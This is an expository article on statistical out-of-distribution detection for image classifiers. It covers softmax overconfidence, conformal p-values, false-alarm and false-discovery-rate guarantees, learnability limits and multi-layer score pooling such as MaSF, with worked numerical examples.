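# Statistical out-of-distribution detection with explanations for image classifiers

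## Images a classifier was not trained for, and how a detector flags them

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign every picture to one class on a fixed list. A classifier for animals has no output for "no animal here", so it may well label a landscape "dolphin". Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, worked with a network for fifty animal classes that labels 92% of unseen animal photographs correctly. They also tested it on collections of scenes and textures, and they show pictures from outside the fifty classes that the network labelled "Dolphin". A detector, a second program that checks whether a picture resembles the training data, flagged one of these pictures and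 missed another. Research on the problem covers both the statistical tests that decide when to flag a picture and the methods that show a person why it was flagged.

### From pixels to a class probability

Most image classifiers work in two stages, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write as one function applied after another. All layers but the last turn the pixels into a feature vector, a list of numbers by which the network represents the image. The last layer combines those numbers into one score per class, called a logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

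p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

These probabilities add up to 100% over the listed classes, which leaves none for "none of these". They depend only on the gaps between logits. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes give the first class a probability of 94%. Logits of 0, −3 and −4 also give it 94%, although every class now scores five points lower. A picture that matches every class poorly can therefore get the same high probability as a picture that matches one class well.

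In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave the top class an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability.

There is also a proof for ReLU networks, a common family whose layers replace negative numbers with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the logits are linear functions of the input, plus a constant. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input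 eventually stays in a single region, where the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the factor and the top probability tends to 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in that region, which holds for practically any trained network. But pixel values have a fixed range, so a real image cannot be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. For images, the case against trusting high probabilities rests on experiments like the one with noise.

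Li and colleagues trace the problem to the features a classifier learns. Training strengthens the features that separate the listed classes from each other and need not produce any others. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an airplane "cat" with high probability if the airplane has whatever feature distinguishes cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and a standard distance between feature vectors separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance.

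The top probability is misleading as a measure of confidence, but it can still help rank images from familiar to strange. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, images the classifier was not trained for received lower top probabilities on average than familiar ones, even when both were high.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines an OOD source as one that has appreciable probability only where the ID source has practically none. Under its convention, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals, but a blurred photograph of a dog is not if "dog" is one of the classifier's classes, even if no training image was blurred. Most experiments in the field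 accordingly test for new classes, not new camera conditions.

Near-OOD images closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD images plainly differ from them. For a classifier with ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, photographs of bottles and apples count as near and handwritten digits as far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defined near-OOD sets as those where only the class is new, and far-OOD sets as those where the style of the picture changes too. Zhang and colleagues found that content no longer gave a clear division for the thousand varied classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, so they grouped the test sets by how hard they were to detect. Near-OOD images on ImageNet are therefore harder to detect by definition.

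### The detector as a hypothesis test

A detector gives each image a detector score, which measures how unusual the image looks, and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Papers differ on the direction of the scale, but here a higher score always means a more unusual image. A post-hoc detector works on a trained classifier without retraining it. The simplest example is the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low.

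In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) set the threshold by treating the decision to flag an image as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the image is ID. The p-value is the probability that an ID image would score at least as high as the image being tested. To estimate it, the user scores a calibration set of ID images kept out of training. If 30 out of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is about 3%. (A small correction to this count gives the conformal p-value, whose guarantees are covered in the next section.) The user then picks a limit, say 5%, and flags every image whose p-value is at or below it.

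Such a test can wrongly flag an ID image or miss an OOD one. The chosen limit controls the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ID images that the test wrongly flags (the Type I error rate). Power is the share of OOD images that the test correctly flags, and no choice of limit can guarantee a given power because it depends on what the OOD images look like, and nobody has those images in advance.

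A p-value is not the probability that the image is ID, although *STOOD-X methodology* (Luengo and Herrera, 2025) describes its detector's p-value as showing how likely the image is to belong to the original distribution. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, the limit is 5% and the power is 80%. The test flags 80 OOD images and, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 495 of the 9,900 ID images. So 86% of the flagged images are ID, even though each had a p-value of 5% or less. Working out how likely a flagged image is to be OOD also requires knowing how common OOD images are, which the p-value does not include.

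Tests also differ in what they assume about the data. The Mahalanobis detector, a standard method from 2018, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to the feature vectors of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest centre, relative to the spread of the clouds. This method is parametric, meaning that it assumes a particular shape, and a cut-off derived from the bell curve will be wrong if the features have another shape. A nonparametric test assumes no particular shape and works with counts or ranks. For example, Luengo and Herrera's detector uses ranks to test whether a new image lies farther from its neighbours in feature space than those neighbours lie from theirs. Such a test still relies on other assumptions, and its ranks will be misleading if the ID images in use come from a different source than the calibration images.

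### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results. Both are easy to compute by hand on an invented set of ten images:

| Source of the image | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| OOD | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD image as more unusual than a random ID image. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The OOD scores 8, 9 and 10 are higher than all five ID scores, which gives 15 correctly ordered pairs. The OOD scores 5 and 6 are each higher than four ID scores but lower than the fifth, which is 7, so they add 8 more. The AUROC is 23/25, or 92%.

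FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 7. The detector then also accepts the OOD images with scores 5 and 6, and FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. If accepting four of the five ID images were enough, the threshold could be just above 4 and the detector would accept no OOD images. The one ID image that scored 7 therefore raises FPR95 from 0% to 40%. In larger test sets, the effect of an unusual image is smaller but still present.

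A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, an early detector, on photographs of house numbers, with a classifier trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles. The AUROC was 90%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector missed 51% of the house numbers. They also point out that both measures depend only on the overlap between the two groups of scores. In the toy set, changing the 10 to 1,000 would not change either result, although a wide gap makes a workable threshold much easier to find.

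The name FPR95 is ambiguous. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers differ on which images count as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues and Novello and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so their figure is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. On the toy set, that means catching all five OOD images with a threshold just below 5, and wrongly flagging the ID image with score 7. For the same detector and scores, FPR95 is then 20% instead of 40%, while AUROC is still 92%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so.

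From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and a false alarm means a flagged ID image. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate is 5% and FPR95 is 100% minus the power.

### Four ways to explain a flag

A radiologist or an engineer can tell from a score that a picture is unusual, but not what is unusual about it. One kind of explanation shows the picture beside the training images with the closest feature vectors, so that a person can judge the resemblance. A heat map marks the regions that most influenced the decision. A concept explanation shows how strongly the picture activates directions or units in feature space that respond to something a person can name. In the dolphin example, Choi and colleagues found that "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea" were the important concepts. A counterfactual is a version of the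 picture, changed as little as possible, on which the decision would differ. Any of these can look convincing and still be wrong about the detector, so researchers also assess faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the detector computed.

### From the softmax baseline to detectors that explain

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their baseline at a conference in 2017, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Liang and colleagues followed within the year with ODIN, which changes the baseline in two ways. It divides all logits by a large constant, the temperature (1,000 in their best-known test), before applying softmax. It also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, because the increase tends to be larger for ID images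 than for OOD images. ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a ten-class classifier, with cropped pictures from another collection as OOD images.

That gain did not hold in every test. Liang and colleagues had tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each OOD collection they then tested on, which no user would have. Zhang and colleagues used separate images for tuning and left out two of the ODIN test sets because their pictures contained obvious artefacts. Under these conditions, ODIN reached an AUROC of 82.9% on near-OOD images for a ten-class classifier, against 88.0% for the plain baseline. On far-OOD images for ImageNet, it still outperformed the baseline, 89.5% to 85.2%.

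Researchers then looked for better signals, in a sequence that *SABRE* (2026) describes. The Mahalanobis detector (2018) uses feature vectors instead of class probabilities. The energy score (2020) uses the logits and keeps information that softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is 5.07 for the logits 5, 2 and 1 but only 0.07 for 0, −3 and −4, although softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. Detectors from 2022 measure the distance to the nearest training images, without assuming that the training data has a particular shape. Recent work often combines signals. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combine energy with two measures of how stable the classifier's output is. They report a higher average AUROC than 15 other post-hoc detectors on images altered to mislead the classifier, but their detector is only competitive on standard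 tests.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks that shared one architecture and differed only in their training. A network's classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the detectors worked on it, and many detectors did worse when training departed from the standard recipe.

Explanation came late to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In 2023, Choi and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first method for interpreting an OOD detector's decisions in terms a person can understand. Their method treats the detector as a black box. Luengo and Herrera's STOOD-X combines detection and explanation by drawing on the training images used in its statistical test to show a person why it flagged an image.

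## What can be proved about false alarms

A user can prove a limit on a detector's false-alarm rate without any OOD images. The method compares a new image's score with the scores of a calibration set, and the proof works for any classifier and any detector score. But the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with any one set may be higher. No similar proof exists for the detector's power, which is the share of OOD images it flags.

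### The conformal p-value

With a calibration set of n images, the conformal p-value of a new image is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself. Without it, an image that scored higher than every calibration image would get a p-value of zero, as if no ID image could score that high.

The proof that this p-value is valid rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. If the new image is ID, it is exchangeable with the calibration images. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new score's rank among all n + 1 scores, counted from the top, then takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). An image with rank k has k − 1 calibration scores above it, so its p-value is k/(n + 1). For any level α, the p-value is at or below α exactly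 when the rank is at most α(n + 1). The probability of that is α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number, divided by n + 1, which never exceeds α.

Tied scores can only raise the count in the numerator, so the limit still holds. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, add that without ties the false-alarm rate is also at least α − 1/(n + 1). The test is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary when n is large. A user can break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

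For example, with n = 999 calibration scores, the new image's score brings the total to 1,000. At a level of 5%, the test flags the image if its score ranks in the top 50, meaning at most 49 calibration scores are at least as high. If 30 are, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 3.1%, and the test flags the image, but if 50 are, the p-value is 5.1% and the test accepts it. An ID image lands in the top 50 with a probability of exactly 5%.

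The proof does not depend on how the detector computes its scores. A detector that gave every image a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it would catch only 5% of OOD images. A valid p-value is therefore not evidence that the detector detects OOD images well.

The proof requires new ID images to be exchangeable with the calibration images. Training images are unsuitable for calibration because the network was fitted to them, so their scores tend to look more in-distribution than those of new ID images. Calibration images from one hospital may also be unsuitable if the detector runs at another hospital with a different scanner.

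### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The 5% in the example is an average over random draws of both the new image and the calibration set. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this guarantee describes how the method performs on average across many researchers, each with a different calibration set. A hospital that calibrates its detector once wants to know the false-alarm rate for its own set, which may differ from 5%.

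That rate is random, but its distribution is known exactly if the scores have no ties. With n = 999 and a level of 5%, the test flags every image that scores above the 50th highest calibration score, so the realised false-alarm rate is the share of all ID images above that score. Each calibration score has some share of all ID images above it, and these 999 shares behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The realised false-alarm rate is the 50th smallest of them, so it follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution. In general, the distribution is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

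Beta(50, 950) has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a realised false-alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half give a rate above 5%.

The spread matters more at strict levels. Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation divided by the level α is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration images, so it depends on how many of those images lie beyond the threshold. With 100 calibration images and a level of 10%, about 5% of calibration sets give a realised rate above 15%. With 1,600 images and a level of 1%, about 3% of calibration sets still give a rate above 1.5%.

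Novello and colleagues checked the Beta law on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that includes an extra set of about 530,000 images. They split the extra set into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images and set the false-alarm level at 10%. For each calibration set, they measured the realised false-alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The law predicts that these rates follow Beta(1000, 9001), which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones. The images were exchangeable by design because they all came from the same collection. The experiment confirms the law for real images under that condition, but the researchers did not test whether the condition holds for the images a detector receives in use.

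### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

A user who has chosen a single target false-alarm rate can guard against an unlucky calibration set by setting a slightly stricter limit for the p-value. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) use the Beta law to find the loosest limit that keeps the realised rate below the target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration images, a target of 5% and a probability of 90%, that limit is 4.1%. The test then flags an image only if it ranks in the top 41 of 1,000, counting itself and the calibration images.

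Bates and colleagues give a correction that covers every level at once, which a user needs if the level depends on the data. It works in three steps:

1. Consider n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. These stand for the realised false-alarm rates at each of the n possible thresholds.
2. Find limits b_1 to b_n such that, with a probability of at least 90%, the smallest number is below b_1, the second smallest is below b_2, and so on for all n at once.
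3. Replace each conformal p-value i/(n + 1) by b_i.

For at least 90% of calibration sets, the corrected p-values keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, whatever that level is. This guarantee is calibration-conditional because it applies to the user's own calibration set.

Many sequences of limits satisfy the second step. Bates and colleagues take theirs from a generalised form of Simes' inequality, which keeps the smallest p-values small. With 1,000 calibration images, a p-value of 2.5% becomes 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to 0.46%. The better-known DKWM inequality would add about 3.9 percentage points to every p-value, so no image could get a p-value below about 3.9%.

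The wider guarantee sacrifices some power. A corrected p-value threshold of 5% is equivalent to an uncorrected threshold of about 3.3%, compared with 4.1% for the correction that covers a single level. Novello and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected p-values on one SVHN calibration set of 10,000 images. The uncorrected p-values could understate the false-alarm rate at very small levels, while the corrected ones did not understate it at any level.

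### False alarms among a million images

In the earlier example of 10,000 images, most flags were false because only 1% of the images were OOD. For a million images with the same 1% share, a level of 5% and power of 80%, the test produces 49,500 false alarms and 8,000 correct flags.

Someone who has to check every flag will care more about the share of flags that are false than about the false-alarm rate. The expected value of this share, counted as zero for a batch without flags, is the false discovery rate (FDR). The standard method for controlling it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all m images from smallest to largest and compares the r-th p-value with the limit rα/m, where α is now the target FDR. The procedure finds the largest r for which the p-value is at or below its limit and flags the first r images.

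An invented batch of ten images with a target of 10% shows how this works:

| Place | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.36 or more | 0.07 to 0.10 | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first four images, including the third. A plain test at the 10% level would flag six.

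The limits come from a simple estimate. If a test flags every image with a p-value of at most t, it should raise no more than about m × t false alarms. If it flags r images, false alarms should make up at most about m × t / r of them. The procedure flags as many images as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α.

Conformal p-values for a batch of images are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, all the p-values are too small. This dependence invalidates some methods that pool p-values, but Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, where π₀ is the share of ID images in the batch. The p-values have positive regression dependence, which loosely means that they tend to rise and fall together, and earlier work had shown that the procedure controls the FDR for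 such p-values.

If half the batch is OOD, the FDR is at most half the target level α, so the procedure is stricter than it needs to be. Storey's refinement estimates π₀, the fraction of the batch that is in-distribution, from the number of large p-values and raises the level accordingly. Bates and colleagues proved that this refinement also keeps the FDR at or below α. Both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets, but Bates and colleagues' corrected p-values give a guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets.

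#### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration images, a conformal p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), however strange the test image is. For 999 calibration images, the minimum is 0.1%. This minimum hardly matters for a single image tested at 5%, but in a large batch it can stop the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from flagging anything.

In the example with a million images and a target FDR of 10%, the limit for place r is r × 0.1/1,000,000. It reaches 0.1%, the smallest possible p-value, only at place 10,000, so at least 10,000 images must have that p-value before the procedure can flag any of them. If 8,000 OOD images outscore the entire calibration set, about 990 ID images will too, on average. The total of 8,990 is too few, so the procedure will usually flag nothing, even though the detector has separated most of the OOD images as clearly as the calibration set can show.

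With 99,999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001% and the problem disappears. If 8,000 OOD images again have small enough p-values, the procedure sets the cut-off at about 0.09%. It then flags those 8,000 images and about 880 ID images, whereas a plain test at 5% would flag 49,500 ID images. But the stricter cut-off that controls the share of false alarms also reduces detection. A detector that catches 80% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5% may catch far fewer at 0.09%, and a weak detector will miss most of them.

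### OOD images in the calibration set

The proofs so far assume that every calibration image is ID. In practice, some OOD images may slip in, because nobody has checked every picture. Bashari and colleagues analysed a calibration set with n₀ ID images and n₁ stray OOD images. If the scores have no ties, the false-alarm rate at level α is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of the stray images that score at or below the test's threshold. For example, take 949 ID images, 50 stray images and a level of 5%. If half of the stray images score above the threshold, the false-alarm rate is at most 2.6%. If all 50 outscore every ID image in the set, it is at most about 0.1%.

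Stray images therefore usually make the test too cautious. They take up high ranks in the calibration set, so a new image needs a higher score to get a small p-value. The user gets fewer false alarms than planned but misses more OOD images. Bashari and colleagues found this pattern consistently across nine datasets. If the stray images score lower than typical ID images, however, F may exceed 1 − α, and the false-alarm rate may then exceed the chosen level. Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon because it requires a poor detector or images chosen to evade it.

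Deleting the highest-scoring calibration images to get rid of stray OOD images also removes genuine ID images that happen to look unusual. New ID images of the same kind then get p-values that are too small. In an experiment on the "shuttle" dataset with 5% stray data, this trimming pushed the false-alarm rate above the chosen level. Bashari and colleagues propose that a person label the highest-scoring images, say 50, and remove only those that are really OOD. In their experiments, this recovered power without raising the false-alarm rate above its target. Their theory guarantees the rate only approximately, because using scores to choose which images to label changes the calibration set in a way that depends on the data.

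### Calibration data that has drifted

A more serious problem arises if the ID images change after calibration. For example, a camera may take more pictures at night than it did when the user collected the calibration set. If night pictures score higher, the detector will raise too many false alarms, and the Beta law will no longer describe their rate.

If the user knows how the mix of ID images has changed, weights can correct for it. Each calibration image gets a weight w_i, which is the probability of such an image under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. The weighted p-value of a new image with weight w is

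p = (w + total weight of the calibration images that score at least as high) / (w + total weight of all calibration images)

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) reports an experiment with drifted data in which weighting restored control of the FDR at a target of 10%. It also states that the method requires every kind of ID image that occurs in use to have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. For example, if night pictures occur in use but could not have appeared in the calibration set, no weights can correct for their absence.

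In practice, the user has to estimate the weights. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) trains a second classifier to tell calibration data from incoming data and converts its output into weights. The incoming data also contains the OOD images, so this classifier may mistake them for drift.

Weighting also raises the smallest possible p-value, which becomes the new image's weight divided by the total weight, including its own. Suppose only 100 of 999 calibration images resemble the new conditions and have a weight of 10 each, while the rest have weights close to zero. A new image with a weight of 10 then cannot get a p-value below 10/1,010, or about 1%, which is the same limit as with 100 unweighted calibration images.

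A randomised version of the p-value avoids this minimum. For an image that outscores the whole calibration set, it draws the p-value at random between zero and the old minimum. The result can be very small, but an obvious OOD image may go undetected if the number drawn is too large. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted scores and compute the p-value from it. In their experiments, this found anomalies where the standard weighted p-values found none, and the error rate stayed within its target. However, the smoothed p-values are guaranteed to be valid only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

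Weighting can also destroy the positive dependence that the FDR result of Bates and colleagues relies on. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore start from a more elaborate procedure by Jin and Candès, which is proved to control the FDR with weighted conformal p-values, but that proof does not apply to the smoothed ones.

### Why no test can guarantee power

A detector's power depends on the OOD images, which nobody has in advance, and it can be very low. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two measurements per image. On ID images, the measurements are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. The detector adds them and flags images with a large sum. If an OOD source raises the first measurement by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the sum has the same distribution as on ID images, so a test with a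 5% false-alarm rate catches only 5% of the OOD images. Testing each measurement separately would work better here, but adding them works better if both rise.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for every detector score, there is an OOD source that the score cannot distinguish from the ID source. The proof assumes only that different images can have the same score, which happens because a score reduces each image to a single number. One can therefore construct an OOD source that produces different images from the ID source but has the same distribution of scores. Power then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and AUROC is 50%.

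This proof allows some OOD sources that would worry nobody, such as one that repeats a few ordinary ID images and never shows the others. Most benchmarks would not count its images as OOD. But on standard test sets too, a score that is better at detecting one OOD source can be worse at detecting another. Magesh and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The energy score detected 97% of the images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, but only 42% of the images of house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector detected 84% of the scenes and 93% of the house numbers. This is a reason to combine several scores, as the tests in the next section do.

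If some images could come from either the ID or the OOD source, no test can avoid all errors, even with perfect knowledge of the ID source. If no image could come from both, a user who knew the exact probability of every image under the ID source could detect OOD images perfectly, because their probability would be zero.

Models that estimate such probabilities can fail badly. Some models trained on CIFAR-10 assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they were trained on. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this to estimation errors, since one would not expect to draw a house number from a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, however many one drew. On that view, the difficulty is learning enough about the ID source from a limited number of images.

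### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm trained only on labelled ID images can overcome this difficulty. Detection is learnable if, as the number of training images grows, the algorithm's expected error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that its family of classifiers allows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of ID and OOD sources under consideration.

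When ID and OOD images overlap, no algorithm can match the best classifier for every proportion of OOD images. Suppose 10% of ID images and 10% of OOD images could come from either source, and all others are easy to tell apart. If OOD images are very rare in use, the best classifier accepts the ambiguous images and makes almost no errors. If nearly all images are OOD, the best classifier flags the ambiguous ones and again makes almost no errors. An algorithm that has to choose one classifier without knowing how common OOD images will be cannot match the best result in both cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that, except for trivial families of classifiers, detection is not learnable if every possible pair of ID and OOD sources is allowed.

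They proved that even without the overlap, detection is not learnable for many families of limited complexity, although limited complexity normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. A finite training set leaves gaps between its images. A new image in a gap may be OOD, or it may be an ID image that happened to be missing, and the training set can be the same in both cases.

Fang and colleagues' positive results need further conditions. For fully connected neural networks and sources that do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so the result gives little practical assurance. Fang and colleagues also argue that detection is learnable for far-OOD images. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of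 Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on how common OOD images are. They advise against expecting any one algorithm to work in all situations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. In their weaker version, the number of training images needed may depend on the ID source, so a complicated source may require more images than a simple one. Detection then becomes learnable in several cases where the stricter definition fails:

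| What one assumes about the two sources | Learnable if the number of images may depend on the source? | Learnable with one number of images for all sources? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a fixed width | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
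| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID source with a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The result in the second row comes with a simple algorithm. If ID and OOD images are always more than a distance τ apart, any image within τ of a training image must be ID. The algorithm accepts those images and flags all others. It never accepts an OOD image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images fill the ID region. The algorithm is similar to the nearest-neighbour detectors used in practice, and it gives a reason they can work.

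Two obstacles remain for real images. The number of training images needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and feature vectors often have hundreds. The gap may also not exist. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may create one in its feature space, but in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the feature vectors of OOD dogs overlapped heavily with those of ID cats. A user cannot check for a gap with ID images alone, because its width depends on which OOD images turn up later.

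## Tests that pool evidence across layers, scores or groups of images

A score that detects one kind of OOD image well can fail on another, so several methods combine many scores into one decision. The scores may come from different layers of a network or from different detectors. Other tests pool evidence across a group of images to decide whether the whole group comes from the ID source. Pooling is difficult because each extra score adds a chance of a false alarm, and scores computed from the same image are rarely independent.

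### Adding scores or testing them separately

In the earlier example by Magesh and colleagues, an OOD source raises one measurement by 1 and lowers another by 1. A test on their sum with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore catches 5% of the OOD images. Testing each measurement separately at 2.5% keeps the total false-alarm rate just under 5% and catches 17%. If the shifts are 3 and −3, the separate tests catch 85%, while the test on the sum still catches 5%.

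If both measurements rise by 1, testing the sum detects 41% of the OOD images and the separate tests detect 31%. Which rule is better depends on how OOD images affect the scores, and nobody knows this in advance.

Real scores also come on different scales. Reehorst and Schniter point out that larger scores can dominate a plain sum even if they are no more informative. Most pooling methods therefore convert each score to a p-value first.

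### The Simes and Fisher tests

Two classical tests combine m p-values for the same image. Both test the global null hypothesis, which is that all m individual null hypotheses are true. With the p-values sorted from smallest, p_(1), to largest, p_(m), the Simes statistic is

S = the minimum over i of (m/i) × p_(i)

and the test flags the image if S is at or below the level α. This happens exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to the same p-values, would reject at least one hypothesis. The Fisher statistic is

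F = −2 × (ln p_1 + … + ln p_m)

If the p-values are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom on ID images, which gives a combined p-value. Two invented images with four p-values each show how the tests differ:

| p-values of the image | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At the 5% level, the Simes test flags only the first image, which has one very unusual score, while the Fisher test flags only the second, where every score is slightly unusual.

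The Fisher result for the second image is only right if the four scores are independent. If they were copies of one another, they would provide no more evidence than a single p-value of 10%, and a Fisher test at 5% would flag 14% of ID images. The Simes test would still flag 5%. Layers of a network process the same image one after another, so their scores are usually correlated. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) combined layer p-values with Fisher's method and named the independence assumption as its apparent weakness. They offered the harmonic mean p-value, which is designed for dependent tests, as an alternative.

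### MaSF, step by step

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, avoid the assumption by measuring how the combined statistic behaves on ID images. Their detector, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), uses every convolutional and fully connected layer of the network. A convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the picture. For a given image and a class c, MaSF works as follows:

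1. It reduces each channel to the largest number in its grid.
2. It converts that number to a p-value by comparing it with the same channel's maxima on training images of class c. The p-value is small if the number is unusually high or unusually low.
3. It combines the channels of each layer with the Simes test. For layer l with a_l channels and sorted p-values q_(i), the result is s_l = the minimum over i of (a_l/i) × q_(i).
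4. It combines the L layers with the Fisher statistic, T = −2 × (ln s_1 + … + ln s_L).
5. It ranks T among the values of T for held-out images of class c, which gives a conformal p-value q^c.

The p-values in the second step put all channels on one scale, and the Simes test adjusts for the number of channels, so large layers do not dominate. A simpler adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of channels. In a layer with more channels than comparison images, that product is always 1 or more, so the layer contributes nothing. The Simes statistic can still be small in such a layer if several channels have small p-values.

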